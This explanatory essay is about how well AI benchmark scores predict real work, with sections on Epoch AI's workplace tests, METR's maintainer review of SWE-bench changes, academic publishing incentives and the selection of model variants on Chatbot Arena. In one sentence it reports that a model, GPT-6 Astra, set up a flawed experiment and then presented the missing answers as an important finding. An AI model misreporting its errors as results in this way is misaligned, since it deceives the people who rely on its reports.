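Ho deliberately picked tasks that should be hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and was the only judge, so this was closer to a demonstration than a measurement. Ho attributes the mismatch with GDPval to testers wanting benchmarks they can run often and mark automatically, which limits them to clean tasks with a definite end.

By October, Epoch AI had turned the idea into a proper test. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Graders scored the results using a rubric that listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the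 model.

The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

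The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but when people graded their work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

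A gap of 17 points between two models with about the same index score is a serious failure of prediction, if it holds up. But the October round had only 11 tasks, so three tasks on which one model fell 60 points behind would account for nearly the whole gap. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks are in the test. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will fail most of the tasks that remain.

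Another test of professional work put the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Both this test and Epoch AI's use realistic tasks, so "real work" is evidently too broad a category for one ranking. A buyer has some reason to prefer Fable for graphics and research reports but may do better with Astra for chip design.

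The two tests undermine the overall index more than they undermine scores for individual subjects. Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, and Lee's breakdown of the index had shown the same relative weakness in GPT-6 Astra. The overall index could not have shown this, but the score for one subject seems to have been a useful warning about work in that subject, even from one version of the model to the next.

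### Code that passes and code that gets accepted

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same piece of work can be judged both on a benchmark and in a real project. SWE-bench Verified marks a repair by running tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code reads the proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and decides whether to add it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines how often the two judgements agree.

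METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and had them review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They could accept it or ask for more work, in which case they gave a reason.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them this time, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If the maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50%.

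Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the benchmark's (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem.

METR made some choices that helped the models, such as removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to ask for new tests. It also counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, which could have hurt the models because some of the benchmark's tests wrongly fail good repairs. To check, METR had the maintainers review failed changes for 27 of the tasks, and they found a wrongly rejected repair for only one. That result is reassuring, though the sample is small, and correcting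 for the error hardly changed the results.

The models also had just one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It does conclude that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified should not be read as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. The tasks are also fairly small. The original human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in well-known projects.

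METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

In an early 2025 study, METR also found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The later comparison makes the result a little less surprising, since a developer who receives a change that passes the tests but isn't good enough still has to find out what is wrong with it. But the study used models that are now far out of date, so it doesn't show whether current agents slow developers down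 or speed them up.

### Why equal steps in a score can have unequal value

Suppose a company has short tasks, which take an employee 6 minutes, and long ones, which take 5 hours. Model A can do half of the short tasks, model B can do all of them, and model C can do all the short tasks and half of the long ones. Two benchmark makers each write a test with 100 tasks, but with different proportions of short and long ones.

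| Model | Test with 80 short and 20 long tasks | Test with 20 short and 80 long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 60% |

On the first test, progress seems to slow down, with a gain of 40 points from A to B and only 10 from B to C. On the second, progress between the same models seems to speed up, with a gain of 10 points and then 40. On the first test, the 40-point gain represents 40 short tasks, or 4 hours of an employee's time, while the 10-point gain represents 10 long tasks, or 50 hours.

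Both tests put the models in the right order, and rankings also held up better than scores in the ImageNet studies. But the order isn't enough to tell whether AI progress is accelerating, or whether a model is "halfway" to automating a job. For those questions, a point has to be worth about the same all along the scale, and few benchmark makers have tried to ensure that. In a small example from METR's data, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of tasks with an acceptable repair hardly rose. Most of the improvement was a shift from code that failed the tests to code that passed them but still wasn't good enough.

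Partial credit distorts the scale in another way. Suppose a report must meet 20 requirements before a client can use it, and a model has the same independent chance p of meeting each one. Then

> chance of a usable report = p²⁰

At 85% per requirement, the model produces a usable report 4% of the time, rising to 12% at 90% and 36% at 95%. The first five-point increase adds 8 points and the second adds 24. In practice, failures tend to occur together, so more reports would be usable than this formula predicts. Still, the same pattern appears on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on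 just 3% of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues give a similar warning about their own 65%. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so the remaining 35% could take much longer than the first 65%. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still save time, but someone has to check and repair it. Once a model reliably meets all of them, that person can stop checking, which may be worth more than all the earlier gains combined.

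The value of a gain also depends on the user. Fable 5.2 is five points above Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz does not find it appreciably better for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who uses a chatbot to rewrite emails would gain almost nothing from those five points. Some users may care more about speed than about the score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages don't show that Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task while Sol took about 75.

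### How practitioners used scores in 2024

People who had to choose a model were already cautious about benchmark scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in September 2024. Eight worked in research, three in policy and eight on products. The product group included a nurse, several engineers and a venture capitalist.

All three groups were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. The researchers generally considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of progress in their field. Those in products and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions, and complained that the tests had vague goals or did not resemble how people would use the model. Some organisations had built their own tests, which helped but were often still not enough. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment.

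Hardy and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, recommendations and social media. All of them were in the United States and at least 16 were men, so the study can't show how common these views were. It also predates the agents that now do much of the work described above. But the interviewees' caution had some basis in experience. Hardy and colleagues cite an earlier study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations set by their accuracy on expert-labelled data.

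## Why does academic publishing reward new benchmarks over well-tested ones?

SWE-bench came out in 2023, but METR did not publish a comparison of its results with software maintainers' judgement until 2026, when the benchmark was near the end of its usefulness. Academic publishing gave researchers little reason to make the comparison sooner, partly because AI researchers judge one another's work by a system that was originally meant to curb exaggeration.

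### From punch cards to speech contests

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that when the pair tried another team's method on the cards, it got 19.6% accuracy, down from the 78.4% its inventors had reported on different samples. Some of that drop may have come from harder handwriting. Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard. One of the method's inventors then trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which was probably the first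 documented use of separate training and test data.

Hardt writes that shared tests went into hibernation in the 1970s. American AI researchers depended largely on grants from the defence agency DARPA, which asked for little proof of progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history of one large DARPA programme whose managers lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded and relied instead on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers gave talks. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

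Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in 1985. Each team's program would transcribe recordings that were new to it, the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another manager, ran the first round in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical model that learned from recorded speech. The statistical model won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

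Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Years of argument had not settled the matter, but the contest did, using a crude score that ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning of a sentence. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the method spread because DARPA had both the authority and the money to impose it. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, but laboratories were soon testing their own systems every hour, and a few joined the contests without DARPA funding.

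Other fields copied the format. DARPA and the US standards agency NIST started an annual workshop on text retrieval in 1992. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), treating datasets as benchmarks became central to machine learning and remained so for decades.

### How a record score became a route to publication

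For a while, machine-learning researchers looked for several things besides accuracy. Koch and Peterson give the example of the learning curve, a graph popular in early papers that plots accuracy against the number of training examples. It shows how well a method learns from little data, but it was largely replaced by tables of final scores, which don't show this. Over time, Koch and Peterson write, papers came to need a record score rather than theoretical novelty to get into a leading conference, though that wasn't the only requirement. They base this on history and interviews rather than acceptance rates.

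The 2012 ImageNet contest showed how much one score could do to spread a method. AlexNet, a many-layered neural network, had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a 1989 network, but its makers had trained a much larger version on graphics chips. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning, the use of such networks, rose sharply. The number on rival methods stayed roughly flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. They argue that when a record score is what counts, the safest career move is to slightly improve the current record-holder.

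*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were unusually good at achieving. The networks were also too opaque for anyone to judge by examining how they worked, so researchers relied on benchmarks even more.

The timing fits this account, but it can't show that benchmarks pushed out ideas that deserved to survive, because the rival methods may have faded for being worse. Koch and Peterson consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture is better or worse for science, and they grant that this one brought the field closer to general AI than decades of free exploration had. Their history is more persuasive as evidence for the smaller point that, in a field that ranks papers by score, showing that the test is faulty doesn't raise anyone's score.

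Orr and Kang compare the field to a sport. Because every basketball court has the same lines, a win in Toronto is comparable with a win in New Orleans. Players can become very good without asking whether a shot from behind the line deserves three points. The Netflix Prize shows what can happen when researchers compete that way. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. The winning team combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. The company had also started streaming films, and it cared more about predicting what people would keep watching than how they would rate it.

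### What earns a paper and what doesn't

A new benchmark is publishable as soon as it is finished, and researchers have produced many. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which about 46% of the relevant AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023. Another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024.

Ott and colleagues, cited in the same review, examined 3,765 benchmarks and found that only a small minority came into wide use. Koch and three colleagues found that research in most areas was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions (Koch discusses this work in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, 2022). So a researcher who releases a benchmark is certain to get a paper and has a small chance of getting thousands of citations.

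A benchmark's chance of becoming standard depends only partly on its quality. A team may pick a dataset because it is convenient. If the team's model becomes famous, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that theirs is better. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points to social and political pressures of this kind in the choice of standard tests. As the dataset's citations accumulate, researchers can easily mistake wide use for evidence that it has been well tested.

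The counts of new and abandoned benchmarks are measured, but the claim that validating a benchmark is rewarded less than making one rests mostly on theory. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) draws on the economic idea that people paid for the measurable part of a job neglect the rest. For scientists, the measurable part is getting papers accepted, so difficult verification suffers. The paper also cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which weak methods spread without any misconduct. Suppose one laboratory releases a benchmark every four months, and another spends a year on each because it validates them. After three years, the first has nine papers and the second has three. If universities hire people with long publication lists, and those people train students the way they were trained, the first laboratory's habits will become the norm.

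Work on existing benchmarks is sometimes rewarded. A study of dataset reuse by Koch and colleagues won a best-paper award in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Recht and colleagues' paper on re-testing ImageNet models is well known. Companies adopted SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version of an existing benchmark, as their standard, but few university groups could have afforded the engineers whom OpenAI paid to check it. A striking audit of a famous test can evidently make a career, but correcting 30 answers in a little-known one, or announcing that it should be retired, seems less likely to lead to a paper.

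Benchmark makers also do little to help others check their work. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results. This doesn't prove that a lack of reward explains the missing scripts.

Reviewers are in a poor position to demand more. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) notes that they are unpaid, have several weeks at most, and in some cases review only because they have submitted papers of their own. An outstanding reviewer may win free registration, and a negligent one may have their own paper rejected, though conferences seldom enforce this penalty. These conditions are documented, but the claim that they make reviewers favour novelty and record scores is a plausible argument, not an established finding. A reviewer can spot a new record in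 seconds because it is in bold in the results table. Judging whether a test measures reasoning requires reading the items, and even Bean and colleagues' experts often disagreed about much simpler questions. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that the field often values scores above the ideas that produced them.

Peer review is only partly responsible. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites research showing that most influential benchmarks were first released as preprints, without rigorous review. Their makers wanted users and citations, which come fastest to whoever publishes first.

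### The winner's curse

The argument about speed borrows the term "winner's curse" from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose ten teams develop equally good methods and test each one once, with a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high. If the winning team publishes and everyone else hurries to build on its method before the next deadline, they will be relying on a result that is partly due to luck.

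Some machine-learning researchers argue that experimental rigour hasn't kept pace with the flow of results, and that this has sometimes slowed progress. They support the argument with examples rather than a measured rate. The fragile results in reinforcement learning and recommender systems fit it well.

Some validation can't be done quickly. A hospital that wants to compare models' exam scores with six months of discharge letters will miss the next conference deadline, and possibly the one after. The models may be obsolete by the time it finishes. Kyunghyun Cho, a researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks the field could evaluate much better "if we don't lazily maximize the number of publications".

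Reusing existing datasets suits the same timetable. Koch and his colleagues found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains, and Orr and Kang mention a dataset for testing shopping recommendations that researchers commonly use to test whether a program can tell a favourable review from a hostile one. Automatic marking saves even more time. If 50 models each answer 1,000 questions, a program can mark all 50,000 answers at almost no cost. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A cheap test isn't necessarily a bad one, and a student without a grant can run it.

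### Fast solvers and slow rivals

The best measurements of publication pressure come from studying papers that present new methods rather than new benchmarks. Physicists and engineers describe fluids with partial differential equations, and standard programs solve these approximately by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have tried to get answers faster with machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined whether they had succeeded.

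They looked for two faults. The first is comparing speeds at different levels of accuracy. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds and has a 0.1% error, while a neural network takes one second and has a 2% error. The network looks 100 times faster, but with a coarser grid the standard program might reach 2% error in half a second, half the network's time. The second fault is comparing against a standard method that is far from the best available for the equation.

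McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. In 60 of those 76 (79%), the comparison had at least one of the two faults. They judged 14 to be fair and were unsure about the other two. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

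They also repeated the main result of ten articles, most of them highly cited, using a stronger standard method. In seven of the ten, the standard method now performed better. The table shows five of the re-tests.

| Equation | Citations by July 2023 | Published speed of the new method | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
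| Advection (transport by a flow) | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Incompressible flow | 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of flow) | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation | 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The literature also contained suspiciously few bad results. In a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned a good or bad result: 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. Some articles reported the running time for certain equations but not others.

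McGreivy and Hakim then looked at 60 articles on another machine-learning technique, the physics-informed neural network, which specialists know to be much slower than standard methods on these problems. Only seven of the 60 mentioned how the speeds compare, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 61 reported it in the abstract. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because an article had to contain a speed comparison to be counted among the 76. Still, the omission in the other 53 suggests a reluctance to report an unfavorable comparison, unless the researchers thought speed was irrelevant.

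McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and they limit it to fluid-related problems. The judgements about fairness are also their own. They blame good intentions as well as bad incentives, since people who hope to make machine learning useful to science are less interested in reporting where it isn't. They add that, other things being equal, a weak baseline makes an article more likely to get into a prestigious venue and to attract citations. Their own list gives little support to the claim about citations, though weak baselines apparently didn't reduce them. Eight of the 38 most cited articles made a fair comparison, against six of the 38 least cited.

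None of this measures how benchmark makers behave, but they face a similar temptation. Tuning the rival method properly, or checking a new test against outside work, takes extra effort and is quite likely to make the paper less exciting.

### A hundred critiques

Seven researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of criticism of benchmarks from many disciplines. They started with well-cited papers, then looked through the works those papers cited and the works that cited them. They ended with about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 (about 110 in the October 2025 conference version), more than half of them from 2023 or later. Each publication had to be mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so papers that proposed a new benchmark did not automatically qualify. The researchers sorted the criticisms into nine problems.

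| Problem | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| Poor data and documentation | A model "detected" collapsed lungs by spotting the drain that doctors use to treat them |
| Weak construct validity | Four fairness tests left terms such as "stereotype" undefined |
| Neglect of social context | No benchmark covered the clinical tasks for which medical staff most wanted AI |
| Narrow scope | Safety tests are almost all in English |
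| Commercial and competitive roots | Companies use scores to attract customers and investors |
| Gaming | GPT-4 solved easy programming problems from before September 2021 but none from later |
| Standards adopted by habit | A standard test image came from a copy of *Playboy* that someone happened to bring in |
| Rapid AI progress and saturation | Several popular language tests predate chatbots |
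| Unknown risks | Telling ChatGPT to repeat "poem" forever made it print private training data |

The team quotes Gehrmann and colleagues, who see an "incentive mismatch between conducting high-quality evaluations and publishing new models". It also connects poor documentation with the low status of data work relative to model work. In its conclusion, the team describes an "incentive gap" between three groups. Academics want to develop methods and publish quickly, companies want commercial advantage, and regulators need to know whether a test is useful in practice. A benchmark can serve the first two groups well and still be useless to the third, so the team warns regulators not to judge benchmarks by their citation counts.

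The review is good evidence that complaints about incentives come from many fields. But the team selected publications for being critical, so the review can't show how common the faults are, and it hardly includes defenders of benchmarking. The team also started from well-cited papers, even though the review warns about citation counts. Many of the claims about incentives are the considered opinions of people in the field rather than measurements.

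### What competition put right

The case for the competitive system starts with how research was judged before it. In the 1950s, on the basis of toy demonstrations, the journal *Science* reported that the perceptron, an early neural network, might eventually make decisions and translate languages. DARPA's managers later looked for signs that researchers were working hard. A shared test made it harder to get funding on promises alone, and Highleyman's punch cards had already shown how much worse a method could perform on data supplied by someone else.

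Shared tests also let unpopular ideas win. Linguists looked down on statistical speech recognition until it outperformed their rule-based systems in front of funders. Neural networks were out of fashion when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet it might have taken many more years to gain acceptance, if it ever had. A committee of experts weighing theory, elegance and promise might well have rejected both approaches. Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", defends them for their rankings.

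McGreivy and Hakim's findings give this reply some unexpected support. They attribute the weak baselines partly to specialists in numerical methods doing too little benchmarking. Without an agreed benchmark for each equation, an author could compare against a slow method, and a reviewer might not know that a better one existed.

DARPA's contests, however, had an independent evaluator. NIST, which had no system of its own in the competition, prepared the test data and ran the evaluations, and the government paid for this year after year. Later researchers kept the competition but often had no paid evaluator. People who write a benchmark now are usually rewarded when the paper comes out, and nobody pays them to look for the benchmark's flaws afterwards.

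## How do leaderboards reward selection and tuning?

The rules of public leaderboards let competing companies test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, or train a model on the kind of task the leaderboard uses. Neither is necessarily cheating, because developers usually finish training with several versions and have to choose one, and practice is a normal way to get better at a task. But both can raise a model's rank by more than they raise its usefulness. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes.

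### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of several universities. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena. Visitors choose between two models and learn their names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings.

A simple percentage of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating and converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. On Arena's scale,

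> chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 10 points gives the higher-rated model a 51.4% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives it 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. The site's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C equally often, the formula puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of their battles. This works only if a single number can describe how good a model is, whatever people ask and whichever model it is compared with.

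The format has two advantages over a fixed test. Visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no answer key to leak, and they ask for things that multiple-choice tests leave out, such as letters and stories.

### Private entries under code names

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, while others are at universities or the Allen Institute for AI. They disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience. One of its models seemed to appear in fewer battles than rival models. When the researchers asked Arena's operators why, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model at once.

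Arena removes such tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to collect their own. From January to March 2025, they used software to sample 5,864 battles and ask the models what they were and who had trained them. Models with code names such as "kronus", "polus" and "frost" replied that they were Llama, trained by Meta. Arena discards the vote when a model reveals its identity, so the sampling had little effect on the ratings. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, and none from a university. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

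Language models can misidentify themselves, as some of Arena's experimental models did when they called themselves ChatGPT. Seven of Meta's 27 variants were identifiable from only one to four replies each, so the true number could be a little different. The period was also unusual because Meta was about to launch Llama 4. But the practice was common, and Arena has never hidden that it does a lot of this testing. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

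### How much is the best of 27 worth?

Suppose a company enters N identical copies of a model and keeps the best score. This produces the winner's curse again, since the best score is partly luck. For evenly matched battles, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. On average,

> best score = true rating + c × standard error

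where c depends only on N, if the errors follow the usual bell curve. The table gives the gain from luck alone.

| Identical copies tested | c | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 13-point rating gain raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent only from 50% to 51.9%, but it can move the model past several rivals when ratings are close together. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

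New votes shrink this kind of gain. If the best of 27 copies gets another 9,000 votes after its release, the 3,000 votes it was selected on make up a quarter of the total, and the expected gain falls from 13 points to about 3.

The situation changes when the variants really differ. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points around the company's average, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of

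> √(20² + 6.3²) = 21 points

and the best should score about 42 points above the average. Only about 4 of those points are luck. Visitors really do prefer the winning variant, so the other 38 points will survive any number of fresh votes.

Cohere's second experiment suggests roughly how large such differences can be. Cohere entered two variants of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in its internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so visitors probably preferred one variant to the other, even though Cohere's own tests had not clearly separated them. However, this is only one pair of models.

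The operators defend this kind of selection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note published in reply. They distinguish it from luck and argue that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right if the purpose is to choose one model for people like Arena's visitors, but less convincing if the purpose is to compare companies. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with a weaker set of models overtook a rival by entering many variants while the rival entered only one. The winner's best variant may deserve its rating, but the rival might have had a better one that it never got to test.

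### Learning from the visitors

Private tests also give companies data. Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives. Singh and colleagues used battle counts to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7%. On their busiest days in the sample, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of battles, while the startup Reka's model never exceeded 3.3%.

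Old prompts are useful for tuning because visitors submit some of them again. In Cohere's set of nearly 200,000 single-question conversations from Arena, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025. The prompts also cover subjects unevenly. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples from Arena. They gave each copy the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's operators compiled from difficult visitor questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

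| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. The MMLU result only weakly supports that interpretation, because a model could learn to write much better letters without improving at multiple-choice questions. Testing on open-ended requests from people who don't visit Arena would have been more informative.

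The operators' choice of which models to show can also affect the ratings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English had risen from 24% to 44% in less than two years. A model that is excellent in Russian but was retired when almost no prompts were in Russian keeps a rating based on the old mix of languages. The Bradley-Terry formula also uses that model's old results to rate the other models. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. The researchers made up the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on the real site.

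### Arena's reply

LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They thanked the researchers, promised some changes and disputed six claims. They also have a commercial interest, because Arena sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses.

LMArena's strongest objection concerns the size of the gain from private testing. The original version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a gain of about 100 points from a simulation. LMArena pointed out that this number did not come from Arena's data and depended almost entirely on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. The latest version of the paper is inconsistent. A summary box still gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while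 the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for 20. The 50-point figure assumes that the variants really differ, and it also depends on an assumed spread of scores. The 100-point claim should therefore be dropped. The 11-point figure measures only the gain from luck, because the simulated models were identical.

LMArena also objected, correctly, that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the original paper had left those margins out. The latest version includes them. They are about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. But Singh and colleagues had entered identical models to show how much luck could affect a score, so the objection doesn't weaken their conclusion that a company with two tries has an advantage over a company with one.

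The dispute about open models' share of the data is mostly about definitions. The operators said the share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The lower figure counts only fully open-source models and excludes open-weight ones such as Llama. Together, the two groups account for 38.6% in the latest version, which is close to the operators' figure. Neither side disputes the large shares that went to OpenAI and Google. The operators say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies tend to have several of them. That may well be the reason, but those companies still get more data.

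Two of the six claims were about fairness. Singh and colleagues wrote that an unstated policy let a few preferred companies test many variants. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. The policy was therefore not secret, but LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the older rules had not made this clear. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had tested no private variants before they began their experiments. Unequal knowledge of the rules would explain why a few companies tested many variants without any deliberate favouritism, and so would large companies building more models.

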